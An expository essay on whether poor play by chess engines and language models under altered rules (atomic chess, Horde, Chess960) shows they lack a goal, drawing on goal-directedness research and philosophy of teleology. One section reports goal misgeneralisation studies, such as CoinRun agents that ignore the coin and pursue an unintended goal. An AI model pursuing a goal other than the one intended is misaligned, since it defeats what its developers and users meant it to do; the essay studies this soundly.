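# Why Weak Play Under Changed Rules Does Not Show That a Player Lacks a Goal

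## Rule variants and the inference from weak play to no goal

In atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion that removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and everything on the neighbouring squares except pawns. A player whose explosion removes the enemy king wins immediately. The pieces otherwise move as usual, so the board looks familiar. But a queen that takes an undefended knight, which in ordinary chess is a free piece, is removed along with it.

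Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play ordinary chess respectably. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti gave two of them (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded) 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. The models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. How well a player plays is a separate question from what, if anything, its moves are for. Readers confuse the two if they conclude from this result that the models were never trying to win at chess and were only producing moves from a stock that suits the ordinary game.

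Atomic chess is a rule variant, a familiar game with one or more rules changed. Players have mostly taken up such variants for amusement or to avoid the memorised openings of serious chess. Researchers use them to distinguish two sources of good play that look alike in the familiar game: working out which moves lead towards a win, and remembering suitable moves from many earlier games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a neural network on more than 500 million chess positions, each paired with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. The training data did not include who won, but the network still reached roughly the level of an average player on the chess website Lichess.

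Changing the rules should help show whether good play comes from a general method or from one that fits only the usual conditions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to eleven tasks, including addition in base 9 instead of base 10 and a chess task in which knights and bishops swap starting positions. A model with a general method should do about as well on the altered task as on the usual one, while a model without one should do worse. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes a related distinction in psychology. Habits run automatically and respond little to whether their result is still worth having, while goal-directed behaviour selects actions by their outcomes. Testing for a goal by changing what moves lead to is therefore sensible, but the result is difficult to interpret.

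### Four kinds of rule change

| What changes | Example | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns | Stays: checkmate |
| Effect of moves | Torpedo chess lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board | Stays: checkmate |
| Condition for winning | Extinction chess goes to whoever wipes out all the opponent's pieces of one type, such as both knights | Replaced |
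| Notation or display | Someone turns a position without pawns by ninety degrees | Stays, and the best moves turn with the board |

A small rule change can turn a mistake into a good move. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a chess variant in which pawns can only move one square at a time. Black puts a knight on the edge of the board. In ordinary chess this looks wrong, because a white pawn can advance two squares and attack both black knights at once. In the variant, the pawn can't get there in one move, so the knight is fine. A player working from memory would reject Black's move, and so would a player who badly wanted to win but missed this consequence of the new rule.

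Real variants don't always fit in one row of the table. Atomic chess changes the effect of captures, and this adds a second way to win. Counting stalemate as a win, another of the changes that Tomašev and colleagues examined, also adds a way to win and leaves checkmate in place. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still has to checkmate Black, but Black's goal changes to capturing every white piece.

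When a rule change alters the goal itself, a player may also play badly because it is still pursuing the old goal. Stockfish searches for moves that lead towards checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues could not use it for Horde, they explain, because the engine is "goal-driven" and Black's objective in Horde is not checkmate. They used Fairy-Stockfish instead, a related engine with built-in support for variants. Their own network, which had only learned to copy moves, did play Horde and won about a fifth of its games against weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish. Judging goal pursuit by results under changed rules would therefore wrongly rank the network above Stockfish, which has the clearer goal.

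Changing only the notation or display seems to be the cleanest test, since the goal stays the same and the difficulty should too. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an equivalent test outside chess in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a target square. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the target, and found no statistically significant difference in its performance. This result won't hold for every change of notation, because a language model reads a board as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format and tokenisation (the way software cuts text into units for the model) among the factors that can change a model's results.

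### Goal pursuit, competence and recitation

Here, goal pursuit means choosing moves because of the outcome the player expects from them, in this case a win under the current rules. For a program, the expectation can be just a number computed for each candidate move. Competence means the abilities needed to turn a goal into good moves: understanding the rules, keeping track of the board, looking ahead, judging positions and making the chosen move. Recitation means making moves that fit the familiar game because the player learned them there, regardless of the current rules.

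None of this implies anything about consciousness. Goal pursuit is a pattern in how a player chooses its moves, and Stockfish shows that pattern in ordinary chess whether or not it feels anything when it loses. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system it describes. On that view, the question about a chess player is whether "it picks moves that lead to a win" predicts its moves better than "it repeats moves from ordinary chess". Worse results don't settle that question, because a weak player who is trying to win and a player who repeats old moves can lose equally often while making quite different moves.

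A player can also recite while having a goal. A driver who sets out for the beach but takes the turn for the office out of habit is reciting in this sense, even though she still wants to get to the beach.

### The argument

Written out, the reaction to the atomic chess blunders goes like this:

1. A player that pursues the win will adapt its play to the rules in force.
2. A player that adapts its play to the rules in force keeps its performance up.
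3. When the rules changed, this player's performance fell.
4. So this player was not pursuing the win.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is false. Premise 3 can be checked by measurement. Premise 1 is plausible, given the contrast between habits and goals, as long as the player has noticed that the rules are different.

The argument is appealing partly because "adapt" can be read in two ways, but neither reading makes both premises true. If adapting means taking the new rules into account when choosing a move, a player that pursues the win will presumably adapt, but it may still choose badly. If adapting means finding the moves that are good under the new rules, a player that adapts will keep performing well, but premise 1 is false because a player can want to find good moves and fail to find them.

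AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, shows that a player can have a goal and still play very badly. It chooses a move by simulating continuations and favouring those that its neural network scores highly, on a scale where a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Tomašev and colleagues trained it from scratch for each of nine altered versions of chess. Before the first training step, the network's scores are noise and the program plays dreadfully. After a million steps, it plays well enough that Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, helped to analyse its games. Training made the program more competent, but it chose moves by their expected outcome throughout.

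An agent's play can also weaken when the rules stay the same. The agent that Arghal and colleagues tested took an optimal step 97.3% of the time on grids seven squares wide, but 78.7% of the time on grids fifteen squares wide. It would be odd to conclude that the agent was heading for the target on the small grids but had no goal on the large ones. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the general point with an agent that builds towers from blocks. If it is poor at measuring the blocks, it will not build the tallest tower, even if it does everything it can with its measurements.

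The obvious repair is to write competence into the premise:

- 2a. A player that adapts its play, and has the competence that the new rules call for, keeps its performance up.

This is much more plausible, but it changes the conclusion. Premises 1, 2a and 3 imply only that the player was not pursuing the win *or* lacked the competence. Reaching 4 requires a further premise, that this player had the competence the new rules call for, and good play in the familiar game does not establish that. A strong chess player's skill consists partly of knowledge specific to chess, such as which squares matter and what a bishop is worth. Changing the rules makes part of that knowledge out of date, whatever the player is trying to do.

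The variant may also be harder. Wu and colleagues attribute a gap in performance between two versions of a task to a model's fit with the usual conditions only where the versions are about equally difficult, and they concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. They note that one could argue adding in base 11 is harder than in base 10 because there is one more digit to handle. Tomašev and colleagues suspect from AlphaZero's games that some of their chess variants are harder to play than others, requiring more calculation and involving richer patterns. A player could pursue the win with the same persistence in two such games and do worse in the harder one.

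A dispute about analogy puzzles, described by Millière and Rathkopf (2024) in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, shows how easily people can read too much into a drop in scores. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles in which one string of letters turns into another and the solver has to apply the same change to a new string. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet. Scores fell, and they took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the scrambled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which language models do unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of always reading a failure as a missing capacity. The dispute concerns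 only ability. Inferring a missing *goal* from a drop in scores requires a further step, and trouble with counting, or its equivalent in chess, undermines that inference too.

I think there is good reason not to define goal-directedness as performance on the task, although Everitt and colleagues observe that earlier work in AI often equated the two. Someone could use that definition to defend the inference from weak play, since a drop in performance would then be a drop in goal-directedness by definition. But it would also make a beginner who loses every game while trying as hard as she can barely goal-directed, and a bored grandmaster who beats her without much effort highly goal-directed.

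A more modest defence treats the drop as evidence, not proof. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely a drop is for a player without the goal than for a player with the goal and ordinary limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player who only recites would do worse under new rules 95 times in 100, and a player who pursues the win with middling competence would do worse 85 times in 100. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should respond to a drop by raising the chance of recitation only from 50% to 95/(95 + 85), or about 53%.

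### A strong conclusion and a weaker one

If a player understands a new rule and the variant is not much harder than the original game, fully general skill should carry over. Worse play under the new rule can then support the conclusion that some of the player's skill in the familiar game was recall that did not carry over. This is a weaker conclusion than that the player had no goal.

Researchers in this area also tend to draw the weaker conclusion. Wu and colleagues infer from the gaps they found that the models' ability depends "at least in part" on behaviour specific to the usual conditions. They also found that the models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, and that results on the usual and altered versions tended to rise and fall together. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Co and Konuganti call their finding in atomic chess "policy-level memorization",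 which is a claim about where the moves came from. In a companion paper, *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, they add that the models can partly use the new rule but often fail to apply it when choosing a move.

The terms used in these studies don't refer to goals either. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) define memorisation as accurate performance on the kind of material a model was trained on, and generalisation as accurate performance on other material. They divide generalisation by memorisation, so a ratio near 1 means the skill carries over. A player that chooses every move in order to win can still have a low ratio if it has little besides memory to guide its choices. For example, a grandmaster who plays fifteen moves of a memorised opening is relying on recall,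 but she learned those moves in order to win.

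## What lies between having a goal and playing well

Premise 2 assumes that the player is competent. Any of the abilities needed to play well, from understanding the new rule to making the chosen move, can fail on its own, and in chess one bad move often loses the game.

### From goal to move in atomic chess

Six such failures are possible in atomic chess, where captures cause explosions. In each example below, the player is trying to win by the rules of atomic chess.

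Suppose a player thinks the rule means that an explosion removes only enemy pieces. The player's bishop captures a pawn next to the player's own queen, and the bishop, pawn and queen all come off the board. The player expected to win a pawn without losing anything, which would have been a reasonable step towards winning the game.

A player that fully understands the rule can still lose track of the board. An ordinary capture changes what stands on two squares, while a capture in atomic chess can empty as many as ten. Someone playing blindfold, or a language model that receives the game as a list of moves, might remember the capture but forget that the blast also removed the rook guarding the back row. Even careful calculation then starts from the wrong position. Tracking can fail under ordinary rules too. Mészáros and colleagues note that their chess network receives only the current board,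 without the moves that led to it. The network therefore can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, and it easily ends up with such draws.

A player can know a rule and still fail to apply it fully to the position on the board. White considers taking a knight with a pawn and correctly works out that both will disappear, but doesn't check the neighbouring squares and so misses that White's own rook will disappear too. White would still state the rule correctly if asked a minute later.

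Look-ahead matters from the first move. Suppose White opens by moving the knight from g1 to f3, and Black replies by pushing the a7 pawn one square. White can't capture anything near Black's king on the next move, but the knight can go to e5, where it attacks the pawns on d7 and f7. Both pawns stand next to the king on e8, so taking either one blows up the king, and Black can't stop both threats with one move. To foresee this, Black had to look three half-moves past the pawn push, to the knight's move, Black's reply and the capture. A player that looks only one half-move past its own move won't see the loss coming, even if it wants to win.

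Most positions are too complicated to search to the end of the game, so a player also has to estimate how good the positions are where its search stops. Players of ordinary chess learn that a king is usually safe in a corner behind its own pawns, with a knight close by. In atomic chess those defenders put the king in danger, because capturing any piece next to the king also destroys the king. A player that keeps the old rule of thumb might calculate four moves ahead without a mistake and choose a position that it judges safe but that is lost.

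Chess engines have this problem as well. In *Ferz Army*, a home-made variant described on a Chesstester page, one side has a king and 25 ferzes, pieces that move one square diagonally. According to the page, the engine will underestimate the ferzes because setting suitable values for them causes errors in the software. The engine still plays for checkmate, but its estimate of who is ahead is wrong.

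Finally, a player can choose the right move but make a different one, for example by deciding on e5 and releasing the mouse over d4. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) includes such slips in a model of how people infer each other's goals. The modeled agent occasionally carries out an action it hadn't planned, and it can also plan poorly or confuse its goal with a similar one. The paper cites evidence that eighteen-month-old infants seem to allow for errors like these, since they offer help to someone whose action has gone wrong.

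Small losses of accuracy at several steps add up. Suppose a player gets each of the six steps right 99.5% of the time in ordinary chess, and that the steps fail independently. About 3% of its moves then go wrong. If a rule change lowers each figure to 97%, about 17% go wrong. These numbers are made up, but a player could become more than five times as error-prone in this way without getting much worse at any one step and without any change in what it was trying to do.

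### A planner, its beliefs and its budget

A compact way to put this is to write a move as the output of a planner, meaning whatever process turns a goal and beliefs about the game into moves:

move = planner(goal, beliefs, budget)

The beliefs cover the rules, the current position and which kinds of position are promising. The budget is how much searching the player can do before it has to move.

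In *Cognitive ethology* (1983), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett explained why beliefs must come between having a goal and acting to achieve it. Suppose an animal has a goal if it does whatever would achieve that goal. Bennett argues that no actual animal would pass this test, because he could arrange to give the animal what it is after only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The animal won't do that unless something informs it of the arrangement. Bennett therefore requires only that the animal do what it has the *information* would achieve the goal, provided it is physically able to. His arrangement is in effect an unannounced rule change, and the animal's failure to respond is no evidence about whether it has the goal.

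For the budget, *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) gives a definite model. It treats chess players as using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations one position at a time and updates its estimates as it goes. At each position, the search next explores the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the search's current estimate of the move's result, and P(a) is a guess, made before any searching, at how good the move is. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is a constant. The budget is the number of positions the search examines. Someone can stop the search at any point and still get a move.

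The first guess matters a lot when the budget is small. Suppose c = 1 and a move has a first guess of 0.6. After four tries, one of them on this move, the second term adds 0.6 to its score, which is a lot when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. After 10,000 tries, half of them on this move, the term adds about 0.012. A player whose first guesses come from ordinary chess will therefore begin an atomic game by looking at captures that were good under the old rules. With enough time and sound judgement of the resulting positions, it will drop them. With little time it may play one, and the result can look exactly like recitation even though the player was comparing moves by their expected outcomes.

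A rule change can cause problems with a player's goal, beliefs or time budget. A new win condition makes the old goal the wrong one to pursue. Changing what captures do makes old beliefs false, including beliefs about what a piece is worth. The player can also achieve less with the same time budget, either because the variant requires more calculation or because the player's first guesses lead to searching the wrong moves.

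Even a single engine can be given very different amounts of computation. Lichess' *Stockfish is learning* (2016) lists 0.4 seconds a move for Stockfish when it plays visitors to the site, and 3.5 million positions a move, or about four seconds of processor time, when it analyses their games. Its goal is checkmate on both settings. The planner itself can also be impaired. For their tournaments, Mészáros and colleagues used Stockfish at its lowest skill levels, which add noise to the search. At level 0 it plays at a rating of roughly 1350 to 1440, far below its full strength, but its goal is still checkmate.

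Research on inferring goals has begun to account for limits on planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) criticises earlier methods for ignoring how hard planning is. It models an agent that searches for a limited time, acts on the plan it has and then searches again. With this model, an observer can infer the agent's goal even from a plan that ends in irreversible failure. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone does not determine a unique pair of planner and goal, so the observer has to assume something about how the agent plans.

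### Stockfish plays Horde

Chess players need to learn very little about how pieces move to play Horde. According to PyChess' *Horde*, the legal moves are the same as in ordinary chess, with some exceptions for the side with the pawns, such as a double step from the first row. The big change is that Black now aims to capture all 36 pawns, along with any pieces they promote to.

One reason ordinary Stockfish can't play this game is that parts of its code assume neither side has more than eight pawns, so the Horde board may crash it. To see what the goal contributes, suppose a programmer has fixed this. The engine now accepts the board and generates legal moves, but it still scores finished games by the ordinary rules, with checkmate as a win and stalemate as a draw.

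As Black, this engine will never find a checkmate at any search depth, because White has no king. It will probably still play some decent moves. It scores unfinished positions higher when it has more material than its opponent, so it will capture pawns. But it won't capture White's last pawn, which would win the game. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the side to move is not in check and has no legal move. White has no legal move once its last pawn is gone, so the engine scores the winning capture as a draw, even on a faster computer. It gives a higher score to playing on with a whole army ahead, so it leaves the pawn alone.

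A player that just repeated habits from ordinary chess would probably take the free pawn and win. The engine fails because it chooses moves by their outcomes and is built to seek the outcome that won under the old rules. So weak play after a change in the win condition can be a sign that the player still has its old goal.

This is a clear counterexample to the inference from weak play, with one qualification. As Black, the engine isn't pursuing the win under the rules in force, so the conclusion that it wasn't pursuing the win is true in that narrow sense. But this doesn't support the stronger conclusion people usually draw, that the player never had a goal and was only producing familiar moves.

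Horde also provides a rough control, because only Black's goal changes while White still aims for checkmate. If the modified engine also played badly as White, the cause would have to be something other than the changed goal, perhaps how it values so many pawns. The comparison is imperfect because the two armies are so different, but the sides are fairly evenly matched. Mészáros and colleagues report that Black wins 52% of Horde games on Lichess.

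The fix programmers made fits this diagnosis. The developers of Fairy-Stockfish, the relative of Stockfish that does play Horde, kept the search and supplied different rules and a different way to win. The project is advertised as offering a wide range of games "equipped with the powerful search of Stockfish", and the program can load the rules of a new variant from a configuration file. Lichess volunteers had done something similar by 2016, when they extended Stockfish to Atomic, Horde and Racing Kings, a variant in which the kings race across the board.

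### Purposes that fail

The idea that something can fail and still have a purpose is older than chess engines of this kind. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early text of cybernetics, calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". It defines a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition of purposeful behaviour, but a clock, like a player that only recites, does not, because its movements, however orderly, aren't directed towards a final condition.

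Rosenblueth and colleagues describe two failures that they attribute to poorly controlled feedback. In the first, a machine steers towards a moving light but turns too far, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses. In the second, a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement, tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth, but his hand shakes more as the glass gets closer and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that the patient's purpose "will not be fulfilled", which presupposes that he has one. In terms of the steps above, he still has the goal but fails to execute it.

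Their definition works less well when the goal-object is missing altogether. The philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed teleology, the explanation of behaviour by its ends, in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and again in a 1963 book. His best-known example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse for the cat's behaviour to be related to, yet it seems obvious that the cat is after one.

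In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) discusses Scheffler's criticism of theories that ascribed a goal to a system based on its past successes, when it had reached the same outcome from different starting points and compensated for disturbances on the way. These theories cannot account for a goal that a system rarely or never reaches. Scheffler saw that dropping the demand for success would allow too many goals to fit the same behaviour, since a crouching cat might be waiting for a mouse or for a bird.

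Tugby collects cases against defining the cat's goal by whether it *would* have caught a mouse if one had appeared. The cat was waiting for a mouse, but its owner might have produced some salmon just as one appeared, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. The cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, though cream isn't the purpose of its crouching. Someone can also set out to lift a heavy weight when they would pull a muscle at once. Adding the proviso that no obstacle gets in the way doesn't help if an obstacle is anything that prevents success, because the claim is then only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. Tugby suggests that it may be better to treat goal-directedness as a real property of a system, and these "would have" statements as symptoms of it.

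Premise 2a, the repaired version, says that a player with the necessary competence keeps its performance up, and this proviso could also turn out to be empty. If "the necessary competence" just means whatever it takes to win, 2a is true by definition and any defeat can be blamed on incompetence. The list of steps avoids this problem because an experimenter can test most of the steps without looking at who won, for example by asking a player which pieces an explosion removes or where the pieces stand after ten moves.

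An account of purpose still has to allow for purposes that aren't achieved. Otherwise, what a player is trying to do would depend on its opponent. The same moves, chosen in the same way, would count as aimed at winning if they beat a beginner but as having no aim if they lost to a grandmaster.

More recent work also allows for mistakes in goal-directed behaviour. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama discuss a well-known error in infants. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place watches someone hide it in another, then reaches for the first place again. They argue that the baby's behaviour is purposive and attribute the mistake to poor coordination among its goals and learned patterns of movement. A chess player who captures a piece in atomic chess because that used to be a good idea may be making much the same mistake.

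### Losing an ability or pursuing something else

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) draw a related distinction in their AI safety paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A trained agent that does badly in new conditions may have lost its abilities and fail to do anything sensible, or it may have kept its abilities but use them for the wrong goal. They call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

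The main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels reduced the problem considerably.

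The agent's score alone could have misled an observer into thinking that it sought the coin with moderate success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the original way still got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. That agent ran straight past coins that weren't in its path.

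Neither category covers a player that pursues the right goal badly. For example, a formal test that Langosco and colleagues ran on a small grid compared only two explanations of an agent's path: that it was heading for some square, or that it was following a fixed policy with no goal. The test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed both to a policy that went to the goal's old location and to one that found the goal wherever it was. It gave 0.0674 to a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. An agent that was heading for the right square but kept blundering could be misclassified in two ways. If its path looked aimless enough, the test would class it as having no goal. If its path still looked purposeful, it would meet their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires only goal-directed behaviour and a low reward, although their verbal description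 excludes it by requiring a different goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or better prompting would make it do the task well. Their example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. With a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and collecting penalties. When they flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a loss of capability.

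That condition is useful because it stops an incapable agent from being credited with a wrong goal. But Shah and colleagues also say that behaviour is consistent with a goal only if the agent performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. By this standard, a losing chess player can't have winning as its goal. This makes little difference for their purposes, because they are worried about capable systems that pursue the wrong thing, which can do far more damage than a system that flounders. It matters a great deal for interpreting a performance drop, however, because the dispute is about whether a player that does badly may still be trying to win.

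In CoinRun, an agent that wanted the coin but was bad at jumping would turn back for it, mistime a jump and land in the lava. It would score zero, as would an agent that got stuck at the start. One might tell the two apart by their estimates of future reward. Langosco and colleagues examined their agent's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels and found that a visible coin made no significant difference. If the agent had wanted the coin but jumped badly, its estimates should have been higher when a coin was in view. Even this evidence needs careful interpretation. The estimates were highest at the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

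## What chess variants show about language models and chess networks

Researchers designed the main chess studies to test memory, not goals. Some studies measured correct answers about the rules, while others measured the results of whole games or the quality of single moves. To tell what a drop in any of these measures implies about goals, we need to know how a player without a goal would have scored on the same test.

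### Knowing where the pieces stand

In the oldest of these tests, from 2023, Wu and colleagues asked language models to judge whether a four-move opening was legal, not to play. In the altered version, the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Each version used 400 openings, half legal only from the usual starting position and half only from the swapped one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

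When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged 87.8% of the openings correctly from the usual position and 53.6% from the swapped one. Without that instruction, the figures were 73.8% and 50.0%. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude scored about 60% from the usual position and between 49% and 54% from the swapped one. Google's PaLM 2 scored close to 50% on both.

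The models may not have understood the swap. Wu and colleagues tested this with a comprehension check, a simple question that shows whether a player has understood the changed rule before anyone judges its play. The question should be easier than the task, and its answer should differ under the old and new rules. For chess, they asked where each knight and bishop starts. GPT-4 got every answer right. PaLM 2 got 23.3% right for the swapped position, so it may have misunderstood the swap, although it couldn't judge ordinary openings either.

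A model can pass this check and still judge openings badly. Answering that a knight starts on c1 requires only one fact from the prompt, while judging an opening requires applying that fact as the position changes with every move. GPT-4's perfect score therefore makes it unlikely that the model simply misunderstood the swap, but it does not show whether the model lost track of the board or failed to apply the information it had. Wu and colleagues also concede that they relied on intuition to decide which questions counted as simpler.

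The design can test for recitation because every opening that was legal from one starting position was illegal from the other. If GPT-4 had ignored the swap and judged by the usual position, it would have been right only about 12% of the time. It scored 53.6%, so it wasn't doing that consistently. It may have mixed up the two positions, guessed, or leaned towards one answer, since calling every opening illegal would give exactly 50%.

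None of this is evidence about whether GPT-4 would try to win a game, because the task did not involve playing one. The closest thing to a goal in the task was giving the correct answer.

Wu and colleagues point out that the comparison has limits even as a test of ability. Another of their tasks was to name a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. A model could recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose the note, as musicians often do, but the familiar version doesn't need this extra step. A model that translated the swapped chess position back into the usual one would also need an extra step. Wu and colleagues add that relying on transposition may itself be a sign of having learned the tune in only one key.

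They also borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. They suggest that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions when time is short, but not necessarily with ample time to reason and revise. They didn't test people, and they admit it is arguable whether the models had enough room to reason and revise.

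Some of Wu and colleagues' own results suggest that this matters. When they asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, it got 38.6% right with no examples and 88.4% with 16 worked examples. In base 10 it got 98.2% right even without examples, so the gap shrank from about 60 percentage points to under 12. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, but for judging whether a model lacks a goal, it is at least as important that most of the gap disappeared without any change to the model.

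GPT-4 showed a similar effect in the card game SET, where it had to pick the card that completes a set of three. It never failed under the usual rules. Under a changed rule about the number on the cards, it picked correctly 21% of the time, or 61% when told to think step by step. But thinking step by step also raised its score on a check of whether it understood the new rule, from 74% to 96%, so part of the improvement may have come from understanding the rule better rather than applying it better.

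### A network that only copied moves

Whole games bear more directly on the question of goals, because a player can win them. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It assigns a probability to every possible move and plays the most likely one, without searching ahead. The researchers put it on Lichess, where people and programs could play against it, and entered it in tournaments against five weakened engines.

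| Variant | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players rated lower | Score against engines | Place out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 1550 | 48.5% | 61% | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 1571 | 42.9% | 36% | 5th |
| Horde | 1178 | 8.4% | 15% | 6th |

In the scores, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The Lichess rating for ordinary chess comes from bullet games, in which each side has a minute or two.

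In Chess960, the network's rating on Lichess held up, but its score against engines fell from 61% to 36%. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the opponents. Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start, while people rely heavily on memorised openings and familiar patterns, which help less when the back row is shuffled. If so, the network played worse on Lichess too, but so did many of its opponents.

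The Lichess comparison is rough. The site rates each variant separately, and the network played humans in only 14% of its bullet games but 57% of its Chess960 games. Its opponents were also much stronger in Chess960, with an average rating of 2041, compared with 1572 in bullet. Still, the same network's performance drops a lot or hardly at all depending on who it plays, and the purpose of its moves, whatever that is, shouldn't change with the opponent.

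In Horde, the network won 31 of its 250 tournament games as White and 45 of its 250 as Black, or about 15% of all 500. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 76 games as Black, which would raise its overall share to about a fifth, but 76 is the total for both colours. In their table of results, the engines won 205 of the games the network played as Black and none were draws, which leaves 45 wins for the network.

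The correction matters because Mészáros and colleagues treat the difference as meaningful. They observe that the network plays better as Black, with a new objective, than as White with 36 pawns and the usual one, and that as Black it "learns the strategy that capturing pieces is advantageous". A lead of 76 wins to 31 would be striking, but 45 to 31 is modest, and the game slightly favours Black anyway. Habit could also explain the lead, since a player that takes free pieces as it would in ordinary chess will sometimes capture every pawn.

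The network also gives reason for caution about inferring a goal from strong play under changed rules. It kept its Lichess rating in Chess960, and it made legal moves 99.36% of the time there and 95.96% of the time in Horde. It fully solved 54.7% of puzzles containing combinations of pieces that the researchers had removed from its training data, such as three white queens, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Yet nobody trained it to win, and nothing in its design compares the outcomes of moves.

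Copying an engine that searches may have taught the network something like searching, in which case it might be pursuing the win. Its results can't show this, because copied patterns that happen to suit the new conditions would also produce good results. A later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited". That pattern could come from a player that copies moves or from one that is trying to win but can't see far ahead.

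In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) shows how well a model can do on chess puzzles by copying. Tang trained a language model with 25 million parameters on about 13 million chess positions, nearly all from puzzles, each paired with its best move. On 300 new puzzles that ask for checkmate within three moves, the model found a correct move in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, which is more than a hundred times larger and was trained on data that included games, commentary and chess websites, found a correct move in 27.9%.

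When Tang trained the same small model only on positions from games between engines, it found a correct move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and most of its answers weren't legal moves. This version had seen fewer than 55,000 positions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of training material from the effect of the amount. But both versions learned by copying best moves, and neither had more of a goal than the other. An observer who judged by results would have wrongly concluded that the higher-scoring version was much more committed to checkmate.

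### When the familiar move is a trap

The atomic chess experiment in Co and Konuganti's *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* has the clearest connection with winning, because it measured how much the models' moves reduced their chances of winning. In all 200 positions, the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Half of the positions came from ordinary games on Lichess and half from atomic ones, and each model faced the same positions under both sets of rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under atomic rules as under ordinary ones, even though the prompt stated the atomic rule in full, according to the paper.

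These ratios come from positions selected as traps and don't describe atomic chess in general. When Co and Konuganti compared positions without that selection, the effect was hidden. In a companion paper, *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, they explain that selecting for traps shifts the test from average performance to the worst case, where old knowledge and the new rule conflict most. They treat the degree of conflict as a setting that a researcher can adjust.

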